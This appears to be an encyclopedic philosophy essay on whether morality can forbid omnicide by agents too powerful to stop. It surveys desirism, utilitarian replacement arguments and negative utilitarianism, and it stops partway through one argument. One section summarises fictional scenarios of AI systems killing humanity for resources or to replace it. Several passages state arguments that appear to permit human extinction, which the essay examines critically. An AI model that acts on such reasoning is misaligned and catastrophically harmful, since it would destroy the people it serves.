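# Can morality forbid the destruction of humanity by agents powerful enough to carry it out and determined to do so?

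## What the question asks and what "prohibit" can mean

Omnicide is the deliberate killing of all human beings. Nearly everyone who writes about it condemns it, but philosophers disagree about what that condemnation means when the killer is too strong to stop and does not care what anyone thinks. The disagreement belongs partly to normative ethics, the study of which acts are right or wrong, and partly to metaethics, which asks what moral claims mean and whether they give people reasons to act. Many of the examples come from a newer literature on human extinction, which grew out of worry about nuclear weapons and later technologies.

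Several kinds of moral theory bear on the question. On a desire-based theory, value or moral judgement depends on what beings desire. For example, Fyfe (2009) holds in *The Value of Human Survival* that value exists only as a relation between states of affairs and desires, so a world without people is good or bad only to the extent that it fulfils or thwarts desires. Consequentialists hold that whether an act is right depends only on the value of its outcome, and utilitarians, the best-known consequentialists, measure that value in welfare. On a rule-based theory, an act is right or wrong because of a rule or duty that applies to it, whatever that particular act's outcome.

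### The standard case

Suppose that an agent wants to kill every human being and is able to, that nobody can stop or punish it, and that it is well informed and consistent. Each assumption rules out a familiar reply.

The agent is powerful enough to need no accomplices, whom others might dissuade. Torres (2016), in *Agential Risks*, illustrates this idea by asking who would push a "doomsday button" if everyone on Earth had access to one. The agent is also immune to threats and retaliation, so it has nothing to fear from them before or after the act. Because it is well informed, it already knows how its victims would suffer and what they would lose, and no further fact will change its mind. Because it is consistent, nobody can show that it is defeating its own purposes. And it wants the act, or what the act will bring, more than it wants anything that depends on people staying alive.

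That last assumption excludes most of the dangerous agents that first come to mind. *Who would destroy the world?* (Torres 2016) uses the Irish Republican Army, the Islamic State and North Korea as examples of agents whose goals require a surviving population. The Irish Republican Army, for instance, could not reclaim Northern Ireland if everyone there were dead. For such agents, the case against omnicide needs no moral premise, because the act would defeat their own goals. Even people who would like to destroy the world differ in their aims. *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists* distinguishes four: killing a large part of the population, destroying civilisation, setting off global violence or an apocalyptic war, and causing human extinction. Only an agent with the fourth aim comes near the standard case. That case is therefore an idealisation, used to show how much of a prohibition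 remains once fear, ignorance and confusion are set aside.

### Why an agent might want it

Agents may want to destroy humanity for different reasons, and a moral argument that works on one may fail on another. Four cases matter most. The agent may be indifferent to humans and kill them to achieve something else, it may hate them, it may believe it is doing good, or it may want to die along with everyone.

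Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, sort imagined catastrophes by whether anyone intended to kill and, if so, whether it was a state, an institution, a few individuals or an AI system. In their story about individuals, would-be killers have four motives. Some want justice for past evils such as genocide or harm to the environment. Others want a "fresh start" in which AI replaces humans, or want to end human suffering by ending human life. The rest feel that killing literally everyone is the most complete expression of their own dominance. An agent who wants to end suffering or make a fresh start thinks it is doing good. An agent who wants dominance acts from hatred, or at least hostility. An agent who wants justice could belong to either group, depending on whether it is acting on a principle or a grudge.

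Killing out of indifference appears elsewhere in the taxonomy. In one of Critch and Tsimerman's stories, AI systems that run the economy no longer need people and begin to harvest them, along with the rest of the living world, for building material and fuel. In another, which they class as unintentional, machines cover farmland with solar panels because agriculture pays less, and most of the remaining humans starve. An agent that never meant to kill anyone has not committed omnicide in the strict sense, but one that knows its act will kill everyone and goes ahead because it does not mind has at least come very close.

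The taxonomy's list omits the wish to die with the others, which Torres makes central. According to Torres, an agent who intends human extinction must want every other human dead and also place no value on its own survival. Torres coins the term "true omnicide" for this combination. For a human agent, this is almost a logical requirement, because someone who kills everyone else and lives on has left one human alive. Indifferent or hostile agents who expect to enjoy the result are therefore easier to imagine as nonhuman.

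All this is modest evidence. The 2025 scenarios are fiction, written to answer people who ask how AI could possibly kill everyone, and they show that the motives are intelligible but not that they are common. The one real group that Critch and Tsimerman mention at this point, the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, rejects violence and coercion, as Torres notes. Torres also found no notable group, as of 2016, that had wanted both to kill everyone and to die. The nearest individual examples are school shooters such as the two adolescents who attacked Columbine High School in 1999, and the judgement that they would have pushed a doomsday button is plausible but speculative.

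### Verdict, authority and effect

Suppose a thief who knows that stealing is wrong, but does not care, sees an unattended wallet. Taking it is presumably wrong, and his not caring doesn't change that. People disagree about whether he has a reason to leave it alone, because he wants the money and nothing he cares about counts against taking it. He will probably take it unless someone is watching.

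A prohibition may do any of three things: class an act as wrong (its verdict), give the agent a reason not to do it (its authority), or change what happens (its effect). Any of these can occur without the others. A locked drawer has an effect on a thief but no authority over him. When a man sees excellent reason to keep a promise but breaks it out of weakness, the promise has authority over him but no effect.

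The claim that a verdict can stand without authority is more contentious. Foot (1972) gives the classic argument for it in *Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives*. Suppose we tell a traveller that he should take a certain train because we believe he is going home. If we learn that he is going somewhere else, we withdraw the "should". But we do not withdraw a moral judgement when we learn that the agent has no interest in complying. Kant took this to show that moral requirements have a special hold on every rational being. Foot replies that we treat the rules of etiquette and of clubs in the same way. A club secretary who tells a member that he should not bring ladies into the smoking room does not retract this on learning that the member resigns tomorrow and cares nothing for his reputation there. The rule still applies to the member, yet it may give him no reason to do anything.

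Foot looks for what would make morality different and does not find it. She suggests that talk of the "binding force" of morality may reflect only how strictly we teach it. She argues that to act irrationally is in some way to defeat one's own purposes, which an immoral man need not do. He can be accused "of villainy but not of inconsistency". If she is right, the agent in the standard case is a villain, but there may be no further moral argument that he must accept.

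"Morality cannot prohibit it" can mean three things. As a claim about verdict, it means that no sound moral theory classes the act as wrong, which would be astonishing if true. As a claim about authority, it means that the agent has no reason to refrain, and there is a serious argument for this. As a claim about effect, it means that condemning the act will not stop it. This is nearly true by stipulation, because we have described the agent as unstoppable and determined. But condemnation will not stop a determined burglar whom nobody can catch either, and nobody infers from this that burglary is permissible.

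### The argument from reasons

The most common sceptical argument concerns authority. Set out in steps, it runs:

1. A prohibition binds an agent only if the agent has a reason to comply with it.
2. An agent has a reason to comply only if complying would serve one of its desires or work to its advantage.
3. For the agent in the standard case, sparing humanity would do neither.
4. So this agent has no reason to comply with a prohibition on omnicide.
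5. So no prohibition on omnicide binds it.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject one of the first three premises. Whether premise 1 is true depends on what "binds" means. If a prohibition binds an agent whenever the agent would do wrong by ignoring it, Foot denies premise 1, since on her account the moral "should" applies even to people who have no reason to obey. If to bind is to give a reason, premise 1 is true by definition, but line 5 merely repeats line 4, and the act could still be monstrously wrong. To infer "not wrong" from "no reason to refrain", the sceptic needs a separate premise that links wrongness to reasons. Some philosophers assume this link, including Harman, who in *Relativism Truth and Testing* asks his students about invulnerable Martians with no concern for human beings and no reason not to harm them.

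The main dispute is over premise 2. Kant's followers reject it because they think moral considerations give reasons to any rational agent, whatever that agent wants. Foot complained that people repeat this claim more often than they explain it.

Premise 3 seems true in the standard case, which was built to make it true, but it is less secure in some variants. It fits the indifferent agent and the hater well. An agent who thinks it is doing good wants to do good, so if omnicide would not do good, this agent has a reason to stop even by premise 2. Because the agent is assumed to have all its facts right, any disagreement with it would be about what is good. Appeals to future advantage fail with the agent who wants to die, though it may still care about things that would outlast it.

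### The argument from permissive theories

The other sceptical argument needs no amoral agent. It applies even to someone who cares about morality above everything.

1. A moral theory forbids omnicide only if omnicide fails that theory's own test for permissible acts.
2. On some theories there are circumstances in which omnicide passes the test.
3. So in those circumstances those theories do not forbid it.
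4. So anyone whose morality consists of such a theory cannot hold that morality forbids omnicide in all circumstances.

Some moral theories may not judge the destruction of humanity to be wrong at all. The oldest example concerns negative utilitarianism, which holds that moral conduct should aim to minimise suffering. As Torres recounts, the Scottish philosopher R. N. Smart pointed out in 1958 that a world with no humans contains no human suffering, so on at least some versions of the view the ideal moral agent would be a "world-exploder". Theories that count happiness as well as suffering face a related difficulty when the agent could kill everyone and replace them with happier beings. Simon Knutsson, commenting in 2019 on the forum discussion *How do most utilitarians feel about "replacement" thought experiments?*, illustrated this with a "very powerful" agent, such as a totalitarian leader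 able to dominate everyone else on Earth. The worry has since appeared in the press. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), a guest commentary, alleges that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction to fill the cosmos with blissful AIs. This allegation concerns people's motives and does not prove that anyone is planning such an outcome.

If premise 2 is true of a given theory, a sceptic will conclude that morality, so understood, permits the act. Most philosophers instead count the permission as evidence against the theory. Smart, for example, meant the world-exploder as an objection to negative utilitarianism.

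Toby Handfield gives a gentler version of the argument in the *Journal of Moral Philosophy*. He argues that the main reasons for prolonging the species are partial ones, which arise from the attachments and projects of its last few generations. He thinks impartial reasons will eventually favor hastening its end, and that our descendants may face a tragic conflict between the two. Even if there is reason to hasten the end of the species, it does not follow that there is reason to kill anyone.

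### Killing everyone and ending the species

Humanity could die out without anyone being killed if everyone freely decided to have no children. Critch and Tsimerman leave falling births out of their taxonomy for this reason. David Benatar, who thinks that coming into existence is always a harm, distinguishes "killing-extinction" from "dying-extinction" and accepts only the second. Forced sterilisation falls between the two, because it would end the species against everyone's will but without killing anyone. In 2010 a gunman named James Lee took over part of a television company's building and demanded that humans stop procreating. Torres guesses that Lee would have pushed a button that sterilised everybody.

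The term "human extinction" is also ambiguous about who counts as human. Finneron-Burns observes in *‘Humanity’* that philosophers on this topic do not agree on what the word means. Some count any descendants of comparable moral status as human, even non-biological ones, so on their view machines could replace *Homo sapiens* without humans going extinct. The definition of omnicide avoids most of this trouble, because whether an agent has killed everyone now alive does not depend on what comes afterwards.

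Torres sorts the views in this field by separating the process of going extinct from the condition of being extinct. On an *equivalence* view, extinction is bad or wrong only to the extent that the process is, so it is terrible if people die in agony but not regrettable if they painlessly choose not to have children. On a *further-loss* view, the condition matters as well, because it prevents future happiness, art, knowledge or whatever else people would have produced. A *pro-extinctionist* thinks that being extinct would be better than continuing to exist.

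Two imagined worlds show the difference. One has 11 billion people and the other has 10 billion, and the same catastrophe kills 10 billion in each, so a billion people survive in the first world and nobody survives in the second. Equivalence theorists judge the two catastrophes equally bad. Further-loss theorists judge the second far worse, a judgement that Derek Parfit made famous with his own comparison of catastrophes. Pro-extinctionists generally regard the killing as very bad in both worlds, but see the absence of people afterwards in the second as an improvement.

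The three camps mostly agree in condemning omnicide. Equivalence theorists condemn it for the deaths and suffering, further-loss theorists also condemn it for the lost future, and most pro-extinctionists forbid any route to extinction that cuts lives short. Exceptions include the Gaia Liberation Front, which called for exterminating humanity with engineered pathogens. Whether pro-extinctionists can justify forbidding omnicide depends on their wider moral theory. Those who believe that killing wrongs its victims, whatever good results, have a clear reason to refuse to kill. But a pro-extinctionist who judges acts only by their outcomes has to show that the harm of the killing would outweigh what they see as the benefit of a world without people.

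## Theories that judge desires by their effect on other desires

Omnicide would thwart almost everything that almost everyone wants. A desire-based case against it has to rest on this fact, because on such a theory humanity has no value in itself and no duty holds regardless of what anyone wants. The most directly relevant version is desirism, which Alonzo Fyfe has developed over many years on his blog. (Marks, in *Hard Atheism and the Ethics of Desire*, gives the same name to a different view, that we should live by our rational desires and abandon morality.) Most of the debate over Fyfe's theory is on blogs and forums and is often imprecise, but Fyfe explicitly applies the theory to human extinction and is fairly clear about what he is counting.

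### How desirism works

Fyfe treats value as a relation between states of affairs and desires, so he denies that anything is good or bad in itself. In *Desirism and Objective Moral Facts* (2012), he compares value to the distance between the earth and the sun, which is not a property of either body but which people can still be right or wrong about. Fyfe thinks that desires are the only reasons for action that exist. If Albert wants to be married to Kate, for example, he has a reason to bring about any state of affairs in which they are married.

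On this account, people want the world to be a certain way, and a pleasant feeling is no substitute. Fyfe's *A Basic Review of Desirism* (2011) illustrates this with someone who wants to protect children from disease. A machine that gave him the experience of doing so would leave his desire unfulfilled, because no child would be any safer. Likewise, an agent who killed everyone instantly in their sleep would leave nobody feeling frustrated, but would still thwart nearly every desire people had, such as to see their children grow up or to finish their work.

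Fyfe bases morality on people's ability to change what others want. Someone who would be safer if their neighbours were averse to violence has a reason to give them that aversion, and can do so through praise, condemnation, reward and punishment. These tools work only on malleable desires, so Fyfe applies moral judgement primarily to them. A malleable desire is good to the degree that it tends to fulfil other desires and bad to the degree that it tends to thwart them. Calling a desire bad means that people generally have reason to use condemnation and punishment against it. Fyfe judges acts only indirectly, counting an act as wrong if a person with good desires would not perform it.

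### The wager on human survival

In *The Value of Human Survival* (2009), Fyfe answers a reader who asked why the survival of the species was important by assessing the wish for extinction as he would any other desire. He supposes that someone might like the idea of a world without humans, as others like sunsets. The moral question is then whether this desire is malleable and whether people have reason to encourage it. Fyfe wagers that humanity's survival would fulfil more and stronger desires, for more people, than it would thwart. If so, people have more reason to condemn those who want humanity exterminated than to praise them, and those who want this "are not good people".

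Fyfe also considers someone who wants humans gone because he believes that untouched nature has intrinsic value. Fyfe says this person is mistaken, because nothing has intrinsic value. If Fyfe is right, the agent in the standard case cannot have this motive, since it is well informed.

The verdict is a wager because it depends on an estimate of how many desires extermination would fulfil and thwart, and how strong those desires are. Suppose, for simplicity, that each of eight billion people has one desire to go on living, and that each destroyer has one equally strong desire that humanity should die. If there are five destroyers, extermination thwarts 1.6 billion desires for every one it fulfils. If there are a trillion destroyers, and the eight billion people and their desires stay the same, it fulfils 125 desires for every one it thwarts.

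Real people have many desires that death would thwart, and all of them count in humanity's favor. If each person has 200, the total is 1.6 trillion, and humanity's desires again outweigh the destroyers' until there are two trillion destroyers. The more desires each person has, the more destroyers it takes to reverse the result, but some number will always be enough. A single destroyer could also outweigh everyone else if its desire were strong enough, which would make it a version of what philosophers call a utility monster.

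In the comments under his 2012 post, Fyfe says that the sum need not be exact. He compares it to estimating the total in a few dozen bank accounts by glancing at the largest balances. Such an estimate is good enough when there are five destroyers, but it favors the destroyers if their desires carry the most weight.

Even if we consider only actual beings, the count is less secure than Fyfe suggests, because he includes animals. He argues that few animals would gain from our extinction, since wild animals suffer from hunger, predators and parasites, while pets and many farm animals receive some protection. But farmed animals outnumber people several times over, and many live in conditions that thwart most of their desires. Fyfe may still be right, since people's desires are more numerous and reach further into the future.

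### The thousand sadists

The worry about numbers is old. Suppose that a thousand sadists want to torture one child. If the right act is whichever one fulfils the most and strongest desires, they ought to torture the child. Fyfe complains in *Right Actions and Modifying Desires* (2009) that people raise this "1000 sadists problem" as soon as they see the word "utilitarian" in his theory's earlier name, desire utilitarianism.

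Fyfe agrees that the objection defeats a theory that judges each act by the desires it fulfils. But desirism evaluates the desire to torture, and he argues that this desire tends to thwart other desires no matter how many people share it. More sadists would thwart more desires, so even a sadist has reason to discourage sadism in everyone else.

In *Preference Satisfaction versus Desire Fulfilment*, faithlessgod (2008), an online defender of the theory, argues that we should compare a world that contains the desire to torture with a world that lacks it. If nobody wants to torture the child, the child is safe and nobody is disappointed, but if somebody does, either the child suffers or the would-be torturer is disappointed. Removing the desire removes this conflict, however many sadists there were.

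This is ingenious, and if it worked, it would also answer the case of the trillion destroyers. But DanielLC, who argued with faithlessgod in the same discussion, pointed out that each sadist's desire helps to fulfil the desires of the 999 others, which by Fyfe's definition counts in its favour. Treating all thousand as having a single desire would avoid this, since none of them would then fulfil any "other" desire, but small differences between their desires would change the result. One person might want to torture the child, a second to test the torture chamber, and a third to see the other two happy. A trillion destroyers could differ in the same way, with some wanting the land, some the metal and some the quiet.

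DanielLC also asked why we should weaken the sadist's desire when weakening the child's aversion to torture would end the conflict just as well. The same reasoning seems to count against the victims of the destroyers, because if humans did not mind dying, the destroyers could have what they want and nobody would lose. The reply was that the sadist's desire starts the conflict, while the child only reacts to it, and that the child's aversion is usually not malleable. faithlessgod offered the first point as a conjecture. It does not follow from the definition of a good desire, which mentions only fulfilling and thwarting, though it is a sensible view of aggression.

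### Fyfe's reply and the trillion destroyers

In *A Desire to Thwart the Desires of a Minority* (2016) Fyfe takes up a version of the objection that a critic had set out in steps. Slightly condensed, it runs:

1. Most people want to see a certain minority's desires thwarted.
2. So the desire to thwart the minority tends to fulfil more desires than it thwarts.
3. So it is a good desire.
4. The right act is the one that a person with good desires would perform.
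5. So it is right to thwart the minority.

Fyfe replies that if "people" means human beings, line 1 describes a fact that could change, and we should ask what reasons anyone has to keep it true. Members of the minority have reason to condemn the majority's desire, as does anyone who cares about them. Most importantly, human beings are always at risk from one another through war, murder, theft and fraud, so nearly all of them have reason to promote a general aversion to thwarting other people. A majority that acted on its hostility to the minority would weaken an aversion that its own members depend on.

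He adds that a critic who tells him to accept line 1 begs the question by assuming that the majority's desire is beyond criticism. This seems unfair, because the critic assumes only that the majority has the desire, and uses Fyfe's own definition to conclude that it is good. Fyfe would do better to attack the step from line 1 to line 2, because the number of people who want something is a poor guide to all the effects of their wanting it. His point about the general aversion to harm can be read as such an attack, and it is a good answer to the cases of thousands of human sadists or a bigoted majority.

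This argument does not work against the trillion destroyers. They have no human friends and nothing to fear from humans. They need an aversion to harming one another, but they can have that without extending it to humans. faithlessgod makes a similar point about the sadists, who may well expect to be protected from torture themselves but have no qualms about torturing victims their society does not mind losing. A reader named Shaun suggested that Fyfe must be asking what would happen if everyone had the desire, but if everyone wanted humanity dead, there would just be more destroyers.

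Fyfe anticipates this difficulty. A critic might stipulate that the majority are always kind to one another and so have no reason to discourage their cruelty to the minority. Fyfe replies that the critic is then describing aliens from Proxima Centauri rather than humans, and that a science fiction author would have to tell us more before we could say what they should do. Humans, he says, would still have reason to condemn the cruelty and side with its victims.

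That leaves the eight billion with a reason to condemn the destroyers, which they would have had without any moral theory. The destroyers' desire is bad if only humans count as "people generally", but it appears to be good if everyone with desires counts. Fyfe cannot easily choose the narrower group, because he counted animals when he discussed extinction. In *Answering the Theist's Moral Question* (2009) he also claims that he can find true goodness and badness in any population with malleable desires, evolved or designed, and he mentions robots. A trillion robots who want us dead would be such a population.

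Fyfe could also draw on *kmesons 2nd question exotic choices* (2008), which discusses a doctor who could save five patients by killing a healthy one. He argues that we have reason to want our neighbours to be averse to this killing, because people who kill whenever they expect good to come of it will often be mistaken. He says we then bring the same aversion to imaginary cases, where the right act is still the one that a person with good real-world desires would do. Such a person would recoil from exterminating humanity however many beings wanted it. So as long as the trillion destroyers are imaginary, Fyfe can say that it would be wrong for them to exterminate humanity. If they ever arrived, their desires would be real-world desires too, and he would have to count them.

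If a lone destroyer's desire to exterminate humanity has ordinary strength, desirism still condemns it by a huge margin. But that margin depends on the number and strength of the desires on each side, and nothing in the desire itself makes it bad in every population.

### A desire that nobody can change

The agent in the standard case is determined to destroy humanity, and perhaps nothing humans could say or do would change what it wants. This is awkward for a theory that morally judges only desires that can be changed. In *Answering the Theist's Moral Question*, Fyfe places fixed desires outside morality, on the grounds that moral concepts make sense only "where they can have an effect". He says that someone whose genes compel him to die for his child deserves no more praise than someone who falls off a building and happens to land on the child's attacker.

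If we apply this directly, an agent with a fixed desire to kill everyone is no more evil than a lion that kills another male's cubs. People would have every reason to stop the agent but no reason to condemn it, because condemnation could not change its desire. This would make an agent less blameworthy the harder it was to reform, which is a strange result.

Fyfe can avoid some of this. "Nobody can change it" may mean that no experience could ever have altered the desire, or only that nobody can change it now. Fyfe describes malleable desires as those that experience moulds. If a tyrant grew up cruel and then surrounded himself with flatterers, his desire is malleable in this sense, because experience produced it and different experience might have produced another. Fyfe can therefore still call it bad. He could also judge this type of desire in general, since the wish to exterminate humanity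 is malleable in most of those who might have it, and condemning it in one agent may discourage it in others.

The harder case is an agent that is the only one of its kind and whose desire was fixed from the start. Fyfe defines a wrong act by what a person with good desires would do, without requiring that the agent could have had those desires. A person with good desires would not kill everyone, so the act is wrong even though the desire behind it is neither good nor bad. Fyfe says that desirism explains why people offer excuses to ward off condemnation, and an inability to want anything else might be such an excuse.

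On this reading, the theory still implies a verdict on the act, but it implies none on the desire and offers no means of influence. This charitable reading fits uneasily with Fyfe's other remarks, because he holds that calling an act wrong is partly condemning it, and that condemning what nobody can influence makes no sense. In any case, desirism's advice is mainly for people other than the agent. Since Fyfe thinks that desires are the only reasons that exist, the verdict gives other people a reason to oppose the agent but gives the agent no reason to stop.

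### Preference utilitarianism and Harsanyi's exclusion

Fyfe's critics often take him to be a preference utilitarian. Preference utilitarians accept the view of welfare described in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (Heathwood 2014), that getting what they want is good in itself for people, and that they benefit more when the desire is stronger. They add that we ought to do whatever produces the greatest total of satisfied preferences, weighted by strength. Fyfe denies that there is such a total to aim at. According to *Why Desire Fulfillment Matters* (2009), a person who wants something cares about that thing, and the fulfilment of desires as such need not matter to anyone.

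The thousand sadists and the trillion destroyers are both a direct problem for the preference utilitarian. On the simple count used above, killing everyone satisfies a trillion preferences and frustrates eight billion, a surplus of 992 billion. If no alternative does better, the destroyers are obliged to kill everyone.

Some utilitarians hope that the facts will prevent such totals. *Scarre on Evil Pleasures* (2009) discusses Geoffrey Scarre's argument that sadistic pleasures undermine the self-respect that happiness requires, and accepts it only in part. Even if the argument works for human sadists, it helps little here, because an agent that sees killing everyone as the supreme expression of its own dominance may have plenty of self-respect. A preference theory would also count the satisfaction of the agent's desire even if the agent were miserable.

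The economist John Harsanyi proposed a more drastic remedy in his 1977 essay *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour*, where he defended a form of preference utilitarianism. He counted only people's "true" preferences, meaning those they would have if they knew the relevant facts and reasoned carefully. This makes no difference to the standard case, where the agent is already well informed and consistent. He also excluded antisocial preferences, such as those that arise from sadism, envy, resentment and malice, because he thought utilitarianism rests on goodwill towards others, and goodwill towards one person cannot oblige me to help him hurt another out of malice. The malicious person remains a member of the moral community, but his antisocial preferences do not count towards the social good.

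If the trillion destroyers hate humanity, the exclusion gives humanity a protection that desirism could not. It removes the destroyers' preferences entirely and still counts those of the eight billion humans, so adding another trillion haters doesn't change the result.

But hatred is only one motive for omnicide. A trillion agents who want to dismantle the earth for its metal and do not care that people live on it have no malicious preferences for Harsanyi to exclude. Agents who believe they are ending suffering act from something close to the goodwill he admired. He could widen the exclusion to cover any preference that requires killing people, but he would then be relying on a rule against killing rather than a count of preferences.

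Even the narrower exclusion needs a justification. Harsanyi held that the final test of what is good or bad for someone is what that person wants, and the sadist does want to see his victim suffer. If we discount his preference because most people would prefer us to, we are again deciding by number, and a trillion destroyers can outvote those people. If we discount it because malice is wrong, we are using a moral standard that does not come from preferences. In a related complaint, faithlessgod argues that a broader filter, which would exclude every preference that depends on what happens to other people's preferences, is ad hoc and would exclude charity along with bigotry.

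Harsanyi's proposal still counts charitable preferences, because it excludes only hostile ones. He can also answer that the exclusion is not arbitrary, since the goodwill that gives us a reason to count other people's preferences also gives us a reason to ignore malicious ones. This is a fair answer for anyone who already has that goodwill, but it makes goodwill an independent moral starting point. Adding up preferences cannot explain why benevolent preferences about other people should count when malicious ones do not.

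## Theories that judge acts by their outcomes

A utilitarian who measures welfare by happiness instead of fulfilled desires does not need to exclude hostile preferences, because a desire to destroy humanity does not in itself count in favor of doing so, even if a trillion agents share it. This utilitarian compares how happy everyone, including people not yet born, would be with and without the act. Counting future people makes the case against omnicide much stronger.

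In *The Methods of Ethics*, the Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick discussed whether a person may choose to stay childless. He thought one person may, because plenty of others will have children, but that if everyone refused, it would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes" from a utilitarian point of view. Nobody would die early, so the whole loss would be the happiness of people who never came to live. Killing everyone would add eight billion deaths to that loss. Sidgwick noted that his judgement assumes, as most people do, that human happiness is superior to that of other animals.

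In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit compared peace with two nuclear wars, one that kills 99 per cent of the world's population and one that kills everyone. He expected most people to see the greatest difference between peace and the first war, but he thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater. With eight billion people alive, the first war would kill 7.92 billion and the second would kill 80 million more. But the survivors of the first war could rebuild, and Parfit pointed out that the earth will stay habitable for at least a billion years, while civilisation is only a few thousand years old. If the survivors' descendants had 100 million children a year for just one million years, the second war would prevent 100 trillion lives, more than 12,000 times the number lost in the first war.

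This argument does not depend on what the agent wants or on how many others share its wishes. It does assume that future lives will be good on the whole, an assumption Parfit later hesitated over. Mogensen (2023) recounts in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that Parfit leaned towards thinking the future would be worth it but wrote only that our descendants "might" make it very good. The argument also relies on comparing totals, so it fails to condemn omnicide whenever the total is higher with humanity gone.

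### Replacing humanity

Suppose an agent kills eight billion people, each of whom would have had 40 more good years, and replaces them with a trillion new beings who each have 40 good years. The killing destroys 320 billion good years and the replacement creates 40 trillion, a net gain of 39.68 trillion. Even if we counted each death as ten times worse than the years it took away, the gain would still be more than twelve times the loss.

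Traditional utilitarianism, as Knutsson (2019) defines it in *The world destruction argument*, holds that an act is right if and only if it produces at least as great a sum of welfare as any other available act. In his case "Suboptimal Earth", someone can kill all humans and replace them with genetically modified beings, brains in vats or sentient machines. On this view, the killing is right if the replacements' total welfare would be greater, even if only slightly. The same is true in "Suboptimal Paradise", where the world already contains no suffering. Dale Jamieson described this problem in 1984, but philosophers largely ignored it afterwards, and Knutsson's paper revives it.

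A utilitarian can object that an agent able to create a trillion happy beings could usually do so without killing humans. That would yield 40.32 trillion good years, so the killing would be wrong. It would be right only if the land and energy that sustain humans could instead support at least eight billion more successors with 40 good years each. The sum must also include humanity's own descendants, who might number in the trillions. Utilitarianism would therefore permit the killing less often, but it could still do so, because a successor might need far fewer resources than a human being, and a well-informed agent would know whether it did.

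Utilitarianism could require killing everyone even if no successors replaced them, provided the killer were a utility monster. Robert Nozick imagined this creature in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) as one that gains enormously more from any sacrifice than its victims lose. If killing everyone destroyed 320 billion good years of life and gave the monster pleasure worth 400 billion, the total would rise by 80 billion. The monster's pleasure would have to be vastly greater to make up for the lost future as well, but utilitarianism sets no upper limit on how much one being can enjoy. The monster fits the standard case better than a benevolent replacer does, because it could do what the theory requires while killing for fun, without caring about anyone's good.

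Parfit answered that we cannot even dimly imagine the life of Nozick's utility monster, so we should not put much trust in our reaction to it. This is a fair reply to the monster objection, but it does not help with the replacement of humanity by a trillion lives like our own, because we can easily imagine those lives one at a time. Nozick's own remedy was to add side constraints on how anyone may treat a person, which gives up pure consequentialism.

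One reply rules out replacement completely. It relies on what Parfit called the Narrow Person-Affecting Principle, on which an outcome cannot be worse than another if it is worse for nobody. Killing humanity would be worse for the eight billion people now alive, who would each lose 40 years. If the agent spares them, the trillion successors never exist, so sparing them is worse for nobody and cannot be the worse outcome.

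The person-affecting principle does not rule out destroying humanity for the benefit of a utility monster, because the monster already exists and would gain. It also removes the large difference Parfit sees between the two wars, because the 100 trillion people whom the second war prevents from existing would lose nothing, which leaves a difference of only 80 million deaths. The principle has an unwelcome consequence in ordinary life too. As Handfield points out in *A good exit*, person-affecting views imply that we do no wrong if we whimsically bring about future lives that are much worse than others we could have brought about, since the people who live them would not otherwise have existed. A consequentialist may accept all this and still condemn omnicide for the eight billion deaths, but no longer as the greatest conceivable crime.

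### Which side are you on?

Bernard Williams thought we should not decide whether humanity may be destroyed by adding up the value of the outcomes. In *The Human Prejudice* (2006), he imagines benevolent, fair-minded and far-sighted aliens who come to know us well, conclude that things will go better without us, and set out to remove us. Some humans might find their reasoning impressive, but for Williams the only question left is which side you are on. He thinks we may side with humanity without first proving that humans matter more to the universe than other creatures do, because he denies that the universe has a point of view from which anything matters. We care about human beings from a human point of view, and he thinks we need not apologise for that.

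*Gorgons Visit Earth* (2011), by Speaking of Research, a group that defends animal experiments, applies Williams's question to malevolent aliens who attack the earth. That case is much easier, since a utilitarian would normally fight them too. In Conversations with Tyler's *Peter Singer on Utilitarianism, Influence, and Controversial Ideas* (2023), the economist Tyler Cowen put the harder case to Singer, the best-known living utilitarian, and said he did not think he knew any utilitarian who would fight on the aliens' side. Singer said he would, provided the aliens were wiser than we are, knew how to make the world better for everyone and gave human interests their full weight.

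Singer's conditions give humans some reason to trust the aliens' calculations. On a strict utilitarian view, though, the conditions don't affect whether the killing is right, so aliens who despised us would be equally justified if the total well-being were the same.

Critics reply to Williams that a racist could make the same appeal to loyalty. Julian Savulescu complained that Williams underestimates how much preference for one's species resembles racism and overlooks how arbitrary species membership is. Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, defends Williams against Savulescu and Singer. But even if Williams is right about loyalty, he has explained only why humans may resist invaders who are not human. We can call the agent in the standard case a traitor if it is human, but if it is not, our loyalty to humanity explains why we would fight it without showing that it does wrong.

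### Ending suffering

Traditional utilitarians treat happiness and suffering as equally important. Karl Popper suggested that ethics would be clearer if we aimed instead for the least avoidable suffering. In reply, R. N. Smart's *Negative Utilitarianism* (1958) describes a world-exploder, a ruler with a weapon that can destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. The people now alive would otherwise suffer at least a little before they died naturally, so a negative utilitarian must conclude that the ruler has a duty to use it. The ruler, whom Smart calls "benevolent", has made no mistake of fact.

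Popper also held that we should tolerate the tolerant and resist tyranny, and the ruler seems to violate both principles. Smart replied that we resist even benevolent tyranny because it leads to misery in the long run, and we cannot object to the ruler's act on that ground because it would leave no survivors to suffer. Smart still thought the act was wicked. The utilitarian reason he gave was that many of the victims would probably have been happy, but this reason would no longer hold if life became bad enough.

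Negative utilitarians can reply that killing only humans might increase suffering. Knutsson notes that more wild animals would take our place, many would have miserable lives, and nobody would be left to help them. Mogensen adds that an engineered pandemic, for example, would be unlikely to spread to distantly related animals. Even if all sentient life on earth died, creatures that suffer might evolve again. So a negative utilitarian could well oppose omnicide in the strict sense, but most of these objections would not apply to an agent powerful enough to sterilise the planet permanently. Häyry (2023), in *Exit Duty Generator*, instead changes the theory, replacing suffering with the frustration of needs so that there is no duty to end all sentient life.

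Someone who gives happiness a great deal of weight can still reach the world-exploder's conclusion. Roger Crisp, in *Pessimism about the Future*, starts from an asteroid that would instantly destroy all sentient life on earth and prevent its return. He then describes an hour of torture by electric shock, with its terror, humiliation and despair. His argument runs:

1. An hour of such torture is so bad that no amount of good could counterbalance it.
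2. If life on earth continues, it will include many such hours.
3. So the future of life on earth is bad overall, whatever else it contains.
4. So, as far as the earth is concerned, it would be better if the asteroid struck.

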